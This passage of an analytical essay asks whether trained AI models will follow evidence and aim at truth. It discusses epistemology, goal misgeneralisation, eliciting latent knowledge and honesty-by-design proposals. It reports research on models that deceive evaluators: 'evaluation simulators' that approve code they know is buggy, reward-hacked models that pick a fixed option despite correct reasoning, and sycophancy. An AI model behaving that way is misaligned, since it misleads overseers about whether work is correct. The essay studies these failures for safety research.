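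Another reply appeals to the usefulness of true beliefs. Hilary Kornblith argues that someone choosing between two toasters needs accurate beliefs about them, whatever they want from a toaster, and that the same is true of every other choice. Mark Schroeder considers extending this to truths that seem useless. A mistake about how many moons Jupiter has might lead to other mistakes, and eventually to trouble buying shoes. Sharadin grants that having true beliefs helps with any goal, but denies that every true belief does. Suppose he wakes up believing, on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's twenty-second birthday, and a colleague corrects him a few minutes later. If all he wanted in the meantime was coffee, it is very hard to see how the false belief could have got in the way.

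Instrumentalists can also defend the general policy of following the evidence instead of defending each belief. The policy usually serves our goals, so perhaps we have reason to follow it every time. Worsnip objects that if only goals matter, a policy's usual benefits give no reason to stick to it when it clearly brings none. Côté-Bouchard notes that the appeals to policy and to practical usefulness can defend only the claim about authority. They do not help anyone who thinks that rational belief consists in pursuing goals such as truth, because Kelly's belief about Russell would be rational even though Kelly does not have the goal of believing the truth about him.

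Michelle Dyke grounds the reason to follow evidence in the goals of the community. Groups benefit when their members believe what the evidence supports, and on her account members inherit a reason to do so even on matters that don't interest them. This seems to fit the way people criticise each other's beliefs. Sharadin similarly draws on the idea that such criticism helps people coordinate, so that one person can rely on another's conclusions. But he uses it to explain why people talk as if the reason were universal, and does not think it makes the reason universal. A collective account has a further drawback for the guarantee, because a model might inherit a reason from the goals of its developers or users without being moved by it, just as an employee can have duties they do not care about.

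Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues that evidence permits belief but doesn't require it. Everyone has evidence for countless trivial claims, such as that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper, and nobody does wrong by never thinking about them. Worsnip replies that this works for claims a person has never considered, but that once someone is asking whether a claim is true and the evidence is decisive, suspending judgement is no longer reasonable. A model asked directly about sunshine is in this second situation.

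Sharadin's own solution is to give up the claim that there is always a reason to follow the evidence. People have an interest in a very wide range of truths, and many others are useful indirectly, so there is nearly always some reason to do so. Exceptions are surprising, and we are bad at recognising them, since a belief that seems useless may turn out to matter. This seems the most defensible form of instrumentalism, but it still allows rare exceptions, which are enough to rule out a guarantee.

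Worsnip thinks the exceptions count against the theory. He compares belief to fear. A growling tiger about to pounce merits fear, even if tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack someone who is afraid. Likewise, good evidence makes a claim worthy of belief, whether or not believing it helps. He also observes that someone who sees strong evidence about the unicycles will normally believe what it supports, with no goal involved. If the same were true of AI systems, they might follow the evidence on new subjects without needing truth as a goal. But his observation is about people, and we cannot assume it holds for a machine whose responses to evidence came from training.

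### A survey about indifference

Much of this dispute rests on intuitions about invented cases. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, tested whether people outside philosophy share these intuitions. They recruited 189 Americans for one study and 301 for another, and gave each person one of three short stories. In the first, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but a reliable friend tells her anyway that it is milk. In the second, a woman walks past a sign saying which family donated a tree, and in the third, a woman overhears the 323rd name in a Kansas phone directory.

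Participants first said whether the woman in the story wanted to know the answer, whether she preferred a true belief about it to a false one, whether a true belief would serve her other goals, and whether she had reliable information. Their answers showed whether they accepted the story as Kelly would intend it. More than half gave at least one answer that Kelly would reject, 109 people in the first study and 174 in the second. The most common was that she preferred true beliefs to false ones, which 69 people said in the first study and 106 in the second. This could mean that people find complete indifference to truth hard to imagine, or that they didn't read the stories closely.

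Müller and Díaz then excluded anyone who thought the woman was interested, preferred the truth or lacked reliable information. The remaining 88 and 152 people tended to agree that she ought to believe what she had learned, with average ratings of 5.50 and 5.63 on a seven-point scale. So some people who aren't philosophers share Kelly's verdict.

To find out why people gave this verdict, Müller and Díaz asked how far they agreed with statements representing the rival theories. When the researchers analysed the statements together, the only one that predicted the verdict in both studies was that the woman should prefer to believe in line with the available information or, in the second study, should develop that preference. Müller and Díaz take this to favour a version of instrumentalism on which reasons depend on the goals people should have. The idea that false beliefs might cause trouble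 later, which they tested only in the first study, had no clear connection with the verdict.

Their interpretation is shaky. Someone who thinks that Nancy ought to follow the evidence, for no further reason, would probably also say that she should prefer to. Müller and Díaz acknowledge this but reply that participants agreed less with a statement of the intrinsicalist view. That was true in the first study, but in the second the intrinsicalist statement had the slightly higher average, 4.82 against 4.70. The survey is better evidence that people accept the norm than that they accept any explanation of it. Even if the explanation Müller and Díaz favour is right, a goal that a model should have but lacks will not affect what it does.

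### When the goal of truth conflicts with the evidence

Kelly's cases involve people who lack the goal of truth, but the goal can also fail to support the evidence norms for someone who has it. Suppose the weather model has confidence 0.6 that the sun was shining on a given day, as its evidence warrants, but the day was overcast. If the model ought to believe whatever is true, it ought to be certain that the sun was not shining, even though its evidence points the other way. Carr explains in *Should You Believe the Truth?* that philosophers distinguish what someone objectively ought to believe, regardless of the limits of their evidence, from what they subjectively ought to believe, which depends on their evidence.

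Carr then argues that there is no objective duty to believe all and only truths. If it is raining in Lima and a person doesn't believe it, the duty would seem to require them to believe both that it is raining there and that they don't believe it is. But as soon as they believe that it is raining, the second belief becomes false. Carr accepts that true beliefs may still be valuable, and that this value may affect what it is rational to believe on limited evidence.

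The obvious way to make the goal of truth support following the evidence is to aim for the best *expected* accuracy, as Greaves and Wallace do. By that standard, 0.6 was the right confidence even on the overcast day. But this standard does not help when holding a belief changes what else the believer will find out.

*Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker 2013) discusses a scientist who has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. The only available grant comes from a religious organisation that funds believers, and the scientist lies too badly to pretend to be one. With the money, the scientist would replace many false beliefs with true ones. Believing in God to get the grant would therefore serve the goal of truth overall, but almost nobody would call that belief justified.

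Holding one belief against the evidence can improve total accuracy even when only a few other questions are at stake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.05 that God exists, and the grant requires 0.95. The scientist also cares about ten research questions. Without the grant, their confidence on each stays at 0.5. With it, they will reach 0.9 confidence in one answer to each question, and nine in ten of those answers will be right. These are the Brier penalties, where lower is better:

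| | Expected penalty on God | Expected penalty on ten research questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence (0.05) | 0.05 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Believe, and get the grant (0.95) | 0.86 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.90 | 1.76 |

Believing against the evidence raises the penalty on the question of God by 0.81 and lowers it by 0.16 on each research question, so it reduces the total penalty only if there are at least six research questions. This is consistent with Greaves and Wallace's result, which assumes that an agent's confidence has no effect on what happens. The same trade-off could arise for a weather model if its operators installed better instruments only at stations where it reported sunshine.

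Berker argues that whether a belief is justified never depends on how it affects beliefs about other matters. He calls this the separateness of propositions, by analogy with the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they sacrifice one person to benefit others. His target is wider than Kelly's because it includes anyone who explains justified belief by its contribution to goals such as truth, even if they don't think that every believer has those goals.

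Richard Foley tries to block such trades by limiting the goal to believing truths *now*, so that the scientist's future discoveries do not count. Berker finds this arbitrary and points out that deliberation takes time, so someone working through a hard question wants to get it right eventually. He also offers a trade that happens all at once. A person knows that exactly one of three equally plausible claims is false, but cannot tell which. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −1, believing all three is certain to score 2 − 1 = 1, while suspending judgement scores 0. Believing all three therefore serves the goal better, even though the person knows they cannot all be true.

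The conflict in the three-claim case depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If belief comes in degrees and is scored by the Brier rule, the person does best by giving each claim a confidence of two-thirds, for a total penalty of 2/3. Being certain of all three has a penalty of 1. A proper scoring rule therefore removes the conflict in this case, but not in the grant case, which depends on whether the goal includes later beliefs that the present one can influence.

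An instrumentalist about authority can agree with Berker that the scientist's belief is irrational by the standards of evidence, but say that the scientist has no good reason to obey those standards here. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it further weakens the guarantee, because a model could then have truth as its goal, recognise what the evidence supports and still be moved to believe something else.

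### Whether every belief brings its own aim

David Papineau denies that belief has any norms of its own. As Côté-Bouchard reads an early paper of his, evidence norms describe the means to the goal of truth, and any reason we have to use those means comes from elsewhere, such as morality or self-interest. Worsnip finds passages in Papineau's later work that suggest people without the relevant goal have no reason to follow the evidence. On such a view, we could learn from the study of evidence how a truth-seeking model would treat the warm reading, but not that the model ought to seek truth.

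Carter, in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, agrees that truth as such gives nobody a reason to pursue it, but he ties the aim of truth more closely to belief. He defends telic virtue epistemology, Ernest Sosa's approach, which treats a belief as an attempt to get something right. Just as a basketball shot can succeed, be skilful, or succeed because it is skilful, a belief can be true, competently formed, or true because it was competently formed, and this last achievement is knowledge. These standards apply to the attempt whatever else the person wants, but they don't determine whether the attempt was worth making, just as an assassin's shot can be excellent even though the assassin should never have fired.

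This gives a neat answer to Kelly. He need not care about Russell's handedness in general, but if he takes up the question and answers it, he is trying to get it right, and he does that poorly if he ignores the evidence. This also gives some reason to think the guarantee could hold, because the aim would arise with each new question, including the one about sunshine.

Carter distinguishes two ways in which a belief can aim at truth. When people deliberate and reach a judgement, they intend to get the answer right through competence, not luck. Beliefs that form without deliberation, such as a driver's belief that a car has just passed, aim at truth only in the sense that their function may be to represent things correctly. If a model's states get their functions from training, the function of the weather model's states may be to represent temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. If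 the aim instead requires an intention to answer competently, someone has to show that the model has that intention. A model can say "it was sunny" in an attempt to please the person asking, and then the standards that apply to the attempt are those for pleasing people.

Vermaire raises a more basic problem. He argues that inference lacks the structure of an activity with an aim, and that truth does not guide it as a target guides an archer. People may pursue truth when they decide to investigate something, but he thinks the inferences that end their investigations need a different explanation. Worsnip objects that a claim can merit belief, whereas a basketball does not merit being thrown. Even if both are wrong, Carter's standards are for evaluating attempts. By those standards, a model that ignored the warm reading made a bad attempt, but they do not establish whether it had any motive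 to make a good one.

### What to expect from a trained system

Instrumentalism is a theory about reasons, so it predicts behaviour only if we also assume that training makes a model respond to evidence to the extent that doing so improved its score. On that assumption, the weather model should use a thermometer reading well when someone asks about temperature. It should also learn to use strong evidence more readily than weak evidence, because ignoring weak evidence lowers its score only slightly.

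It is harder to predict whether the model will follow the evidence about sunshine. If working out whether the sun was shining helps it estimate the temperature when a thermometer jams, the model has an indirect reason to get sunshine right. Sharadin's point that useful truths are widespread suggests that such connections would be common in a model trained on many subjects. The model might also follow the evidence on questions with no such connection, because one general method of weighing evidence could be easier to learn than a separate method for each topic. But that would depend on how models learn, and the goal of truth does not ensure it.

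Instrumentalism predicts more firmly that a capable model will tend not to follow the evidence when doing so would lower its score. The operators who give the model better instruments for reporting sunshine should expect it to report sunshine too often. The guarantee argument predicts that the model will treat the warm reading the same way whether or not accuracy about sunshine is rewarded, so developers could compare the two views by varying the reward while keeping the evidence fixed. Steady behaviour would not decide between them, since a general habit would also produce it. But if the model stopped responding to evidence when accuracy was no longer rewarded, it could not have had the unconditional motive that the guarantee requires.

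## The view that a model may learn a different goal from the one it was trained on

Instrumentalists and defenders of the guarantee disagree about what a goal of truth would lead a model to do, but both can assume that the model has that goal. Researchers who study goal misgeneralisation doubt that developers can know this. A reward for true answers favours whatever produces them during training, and more than one goal can do so.

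### The coin and the diamond

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In the best-known one, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still get through levels, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extended the definition to any kind of machine learning and required that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. This requirement excludes simple incompetence, such as a weather model that gets sunshine wrong because it cannot interpret a thermometer.

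In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce the version of the problem that concerns truth. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a high-security building's machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A clever enough plan might fool the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so its developers add a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the system's internal state.

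The developers can train the reporter only on scenes that they understand themselves. It might learn to translate what the system has worked out into human terms, or it might learn to work out what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reporter a direct translator and the second a human simulator. On scenes that people understand, both give the same answers and so get the same score. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

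### Causal diagrams and honest referees

Friedl and colleagues express this problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for its rewards. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a square means the agent has that information when it decides. In the weather model's diagram, arrows run from the sunshine to the three measurements, and from the measurements to both the answer and the reward. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers never observe the sunshine.

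A fact, such as that the sun is shining, is latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly. Neptune's existence was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. People can also have data they cannot use, such as a cloud of points from a drone's laser scanner that only the drone's software can interpret.

The diagrams also represent changes in circumstances. For example, they represent a move to a hotter country by replacing the temperature probabilities. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policy it would follow under every such change, and call it robustly capable if that policy is always the best available. No real system meets this standard, but the standard lets them separate an agent's goal from how well it pursues that goal.

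They then use two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's picture of it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real environment. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own picture, given what the agent has observed. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their errors, he is honest but wrong. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he believes they take bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest, but he is wrong because he misunderstands how the linesmen arrive at their reports.

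Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must leave only one answer with any chance of being true. Second, the agent must be capable enough. The second condition builds on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent which performs almost perfectly under a wide range of changes must have learned an almost correct causal picture of its environment. If the observations give the true answer a probability of 1, an agent with a nearly correct picture will give it a probability above one half, so its best guess will be right. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

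The sunshine question does not meet the first condition, because a warm reading leaves the probability of sunshine at 0.6. A reward for true answers would still favour honesty, since "sunny" would earn it with probability 0.6 and "not sunny" with probability 0.4. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to encourage honesty on any question developers can check.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

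A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both throughout training. The engineer's flawless labels make the code-checking example ambiguous, as some invented pieces of code show.

| Code | Used in training? | Report whether the code is correct | Report what the engineer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a list properly | Yes | "Correct" | "Correct" |
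| Adds where it should subtract | Yes | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| Never stops running | Yes | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| Loses data if two users save at the same instant | No | "Incorrect" | "Correct" |

Both policies earn full marks on the first three rows. They differ only on the last, where the engineer would miss the bug.

Friedl and colleagues call a model with the second policy an evaluation simulator, and they prove by construction that training may produce one. Their example is an agent whose goal is to match the engineer's answers, and which does so perfectly everywhere. In training, this goal has the same best policies as the goal of being correct, so the agent also gets a perfect score for correctness there. Outside training, it gives wrong answers wherever the engineer would. A training method that may produce any agent with a perfect training score may therefore produce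 this one. Such a method cannot guarantee an honest model when the evaluator is perfect in training but would err elsewhere.

More labels of the same kind would not help. Developers could plant subtle bugs in working code, so that they know the right label even when the engineer would miss the bug. This would penalise a model that copies the engineer. But the labels would then come from the engineer and the list of planted bugs together, and a model could learn to predict the labels this combination produces. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers any method of evaluating answers, human or otherwise, that gives wrong results in some situation outside training.

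An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training causes a worse problem. Suppose the engineer passes code with a certain bug 80% of the time. A model that recognises the bug can expect a reward of 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "incorrect", so the dishonest answer scores better. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator when the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer passed the bug only 30% of the time, the honest answer would still earn more, so occasional slips do little harm. People do make mistakes that models can exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

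Both theorems concern models that are competent at weighing evidence. The evaluation simulator has an accurate picture of the world and updates it properly. It can recognise the bug, predict that the engineer will miss it, and answer "correct". In Friedl and colleagues' terms, its beliefs follow the evidence but its answers do not. A defender of the guarantee could say that the simulator follows the evidence about its real target, the engineer's verdict, but that would not help anyone who wanted to know whether the code works.

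### How likely the wrong goal is

The theorem about perfect evaluators shows only that a perfect score does not guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. They do not estimate how often it would produce each, so the size of the risk remains open. Their proof would hold even if an evaluation simulator emerged only once in a billion attempts.

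Real training methods have tendencies that developers might learn to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents in mazes to reach one kind of coloured shape, or first one kind and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Training had not determined which object the agents should choose, but they chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and could then predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

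The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour. Preferences learned in the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. If a similar model could be built for large language models, developers could estimate the chance that training for true answers would produce an evaluation simulator. But a maze with two objects is much simpler than a question about code, and anyone can see which object the agent chose.

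### Whether honesty is the simpler policy

Optimists usually argue that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and that honesty may be simpler than simulating an evaluator. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find the relevant facts in the system's internal state and put them into words.

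Experiments on "weak-to-strong generalisation" offer some support for this view. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts how Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model did much better than its teacher, even though it was trained to reproduce the teacher's labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues suggest that if a model already has the right concept, learning the truth may be a simpler way to fit the labels than learning the truth plus the teacher's errors. They add that the stronger model avoided only some of those errors. Errors with a simple pattern, such as a habit of rewarding agreement, are easy to learn.

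One proposed explanation is that training stopped before the stronger model had absorbed all its teacher's errors. If so, these results are compatible with Friedl and colleagues' theorem about predictable mistakes, which applies only to agents that get the best possible score. More thorough training could then make a model less honest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* examines whether a student needs an advantage of this kind, using a simple mathematical setting in which the student trains to completion.

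Christiano and colleagues doubted that honesty would always be simpler. The human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size however advanced the AI system becomes, while the direct translator may have to keep getting more complex. For example, if the system represents a room as individual atoms, even counting the people in it requires a complicated translation. They also considered penalising reporters for using too much computation, since a direct translator can reuse work the system has already done. That could fail if the training questions are easy enough for a human simulator to answer with little computation, but they thought it worth pursuing.

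*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference for simple rules as a trade-off between the length of a rule and how well it predicts the data. Suppose a rule for detecting subtle bugs takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a rule for copying the engineer, and each label the copying rule gets wrong takes 2 bits to correct. The bug-detecting rule is then better once there are more than 500 such labels. But if the engineer is right about everything in the training set, there are no such labels, so on this account no amount of data will favour the longer rule.

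In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested a case in which the shorter rule, always choosing option A, was plainly the wrong one. They trained small language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems, rewarding each correct choice. Every label was right, but the correct answer was always A. On new problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. When the training options were shuffled too, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right.

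Other models responded differently to the same rewards. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version chose A 99% of the time. Size alone did not explain which models learned the shortcut. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also chose A more often on other subjects, for 77% of a small set of questions on topics such as biology and logic, up from 27%. After further training on shuffled maths problems, two of the three copies of this model still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects.

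Some models followed the evidence to the right number in their reasoning and then chose A anyway. Another AI model judged that about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers combined sound reasoning with a wrong choice. The figure was 19% under a simpler check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. Both figures were far higher than after training with shuffled options. This shortcut was unusually crude, and developers would notice a model that always chose A. An evaluation simulator would be much harder to catch, because it differs from an honest model only where its evaluators are wrong.

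### Using more than the final answers

Friedl and colleagues' result covers training methods that judge a model only by its behaviour, so developers might do better with other kinds of information. Harris and colleagues tried adding a label to each prompt that told the model how suggestible its evaluator was. They trained a small model to say whether proposed answers to one-digit sums were right, but the reward partly favoured approving wrong answers, as a suggestible user might. In testing, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training.

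The model's rate of wrongly approving answers fell from 48% with ordinary training to 22%, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 74%. The improvement came from six of the nine training runs, while the other three stayed sycophantic. The method makes clever use of a model's ability to predict its evaluators by having developers ask it to predict a better one. But it only works if the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is right, which anyone can check for one-digit sums. On bugs that no engineer can find, the model might instead predict a very careful engineer who also misses them.

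Developers could also look inside the model and penalise internal workings that suggest simulation. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for ideas of this kind in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each.

One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames, too fast for anyone watching to notice. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts and then suddenly answer that the diamond was safe, although almost nothing had changed. An honest reporter would give much the same answer each time. But a system might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting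 the word "not" would then barely alter its internal state while greatly changing what that state meant, so honest answers could also change abruptly.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that rely on the last steps of the system's computation, where it produces the predicted video. A human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas an honest reporter could rely on earlier steps, where the system works out what happened to the diamond. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The system can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the robber takes it. The penalty would then favour the human simulator.

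These counterexamples show that a method could fail, and some assume a system that works in an inconvenient way. The Center wanted a method that would succeed however a model represents the world, a much stricter standard than most engineers set for their tools. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. A developer who only needs a method that usually works has more reason for hope, if researchers can find signs of honesty inside real models.

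### Systems designed to be honest

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build honesty into a system's design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. They hoped it could speed up research and serve as a check on less trustworthy AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor.

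The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the data might record that "the engineer said on Tuesday that this code is correct". The Predictor then has to treat "this code is correct" as a possible explanation of that record and give it a probability. Users can ask either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say.

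The training target is the set of probabilities that results from conditionalizing on all this data. Developers must never select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The philosophers argue that a believer whose goal is truth will respect evidence. Bengio and colleagues instead make an evidence norm the training target and try to leave the system with no goal at all, which is why they call it "disinterested".

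The design depends on how the Predictor learns to interpret "this code is correct" when nobody has recorded whether it is. "A good engineer would approve this code" might explain engineers' statements equally well, and if the Predictor learned that interpretation, it would simulate evaluators even when users asked about the facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will usually learn the factual explanation, because a single fact can explain what many sources say. This is plausible for code, since a bug explains failed tests, crashes and engineers' complaints. It is less convincing for subjects where the data is mostly opinions. Bengio and colleagues accept that the assumption needs testing.

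Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to Scientist AI too, even though it is not meant to be an agent. Bengio and colleagues agree that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might contain beliefs that it cannot express in words. They argue that their case for safety does not need a full solution. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with safety checks on its answers, would make some serious harm too likely. They then prove a bound:

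probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance.

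An evaluation simulator is a difficult case for this argument, because a single simple rule, saying what the evaluator would say, produces many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues would answer that such errors move the Predictor away from the correct probabilities and so increase its training loss. That holds only if the loss also increases for errors about facts nobody has observed. The bound also excludes harm from ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes, so it does not guarantee a correct judgment of any particular piece of code.

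No one can yet check these arguments against a working system of this kind. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the data must achieve but do not give a finished method. They do not plan to start from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on rewritten data could show whether the approach improves safety and accuracy.

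## The view that language models have no single goal of truth, and perhaps no beliefs

The code-checking model that learns to predict the engineer has a single goal, though the wrong one. Some doubt that language models have any single goal, because developers shape them in several ways, each with its own standard for a good answer.

Suppose a company builds the weather model into a chatbot, and a user remarks that it must have been a sunny afternoon at the station. The model has one warm reading, which supports a confidence of 0.6 that it was sunny. Pre-training taught it to continue text plausibly, and people who chat about the weather usually agree. In fine-tuning, raters may have preferred friendly, definite answers. The company has told it to play a cheerful local forecaster. "Probably, but I can't be sure" is the best answer by the standard of truth, but it may be a poor one by the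 other three standards.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape what an AI agent does, with no clear order of priority among them. They take this as a reason to doubt that agents have coherent desires, although they also find agents' success at long programming tasks hard to dismiss.

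Small changes in the wording of a question can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model could still have goals despite this. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess with one user and writing poetry for another is in effect two agents with different desires. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. Neither suggestion supports the guarantee, because the agent in one conversation might aim at truth while the agent in the next does not, and a model whose stable goal is to please people does not aim at truth.

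### Which models the norms of coherence apply to

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it. To find out whether such norms apply to language models, Hofweber and colleagues ask whether truth is the standard of correctness for a model's internal states, as it is for beliefs but not for imaginings. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen, but someone who only imagines it hasn't made a mistake.

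For a purely pre-trained model, the standard is only whether a state helps to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues say developers could make truth the standard by fine-tuning the model for truthfulness, connecting it to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true. They think text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the model's states are for.

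Hofweber and colleagues' view implies, oddly, that two developers could train identical models on identical text, and only the developer who chose the text for its truth would produce a model with beliefs. The developers' reasons for choosing the text could not affect how either model treats a thermometer reading. So even if Hofweber and colleagues are right about which models the norms apply to, we cannot predict from this alone which models will follow those norms.

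Norms for degrees of confidence also require some way to measure a model's confidence in a claim. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether the claim is true, then adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and all the ways it might say no. The model's credence, or degree of confidence, is

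credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose someone asks the weather model whether the sun was shining. It gives a total probability of 0.45 to saying yes, 0.30 to saying no, and 0.25 to evasive replies such as "I can't discuss that". Its credence that the sun was shining is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Dividing by the total for yes and no keeps the evasive replies from making the model seem less confident than it is.

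The measure covers only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that can lie. It is therefore least reliable for the models that most worry safety researchers. For example, if an evaluation simulator has recognised a bug in some code but is about to approve it anyway, the formula assigns it a high credence that the code is correct, although its representation of the code implies the opposite.

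The formula does not require a model's credences to be coherent. A model might have credence 0.6 that the sun was shining and also 0.6 that it was not. Hofweber and colleagues explain what is wrong with this using a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If the sun was shining, the two Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52, and the total is the same if it was not. Credences of 0.5 in each claim are coherent, and they are more accurate because their penalties total 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case. A model that aims at truth therefore has reason to be coherent, but a purely pre-trained model does not, because it learned from text full of contradictions and its task was to match that text.

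Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, which makes the norms hard to test. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing to be rational, or it may be accurately modelling contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest pre-training a new model on text whose consistency researchers control. If the text contained no contradictions, any contradictions in the model's beliefs would be failures of rationality.

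They report mixed results from a companion study that used partly artificial text. The model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, which they take as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that only imitated its training text would probably track the inconsistency too. The study also found that current methods of editing a model's beliefs leave it far short of an ideal Bayesian.

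Coherence is also a much weaker requirement than following the evidence. A model whose credence in sunshine jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 after one warm reading would still be coherent if its credence in no sunshine fell to 0.05. Conditionalization rules out that jump, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that conditionalization does not yet apply to language models, even those fine-tuned for truthfulness. People get evidence by perceiving the world or hearing from others, and nobody has explained what the equivalent is for a language model. When developers edit or retrain a model, they change its beliefs without giving it a reason to change them.

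This seems too strict about a model that reads a weather report in its prompt and then answers a question about it, which is a lot like learning from another person. But if Hofweber and colleagues are right, the guarantee fails, because a model could have truth as its goal, and have beliefs, without being subject to the norm it is supposed to be moved to follow.

### Following the evidence as part of a character

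A model might still follow the evidence because developers trained it to behave like someone who does. Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character", as Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) note in *Honesty and Its Limits*. On this view, a chatbot takes the warm reading into account because it is playing a careful forecaster. This is a rival explanation for why good behaviour might extend to new subjects. A careful person is usually careful about sunshine as well as temperature, so a model that has learned the character may be too. But developers could have chosen a different character.

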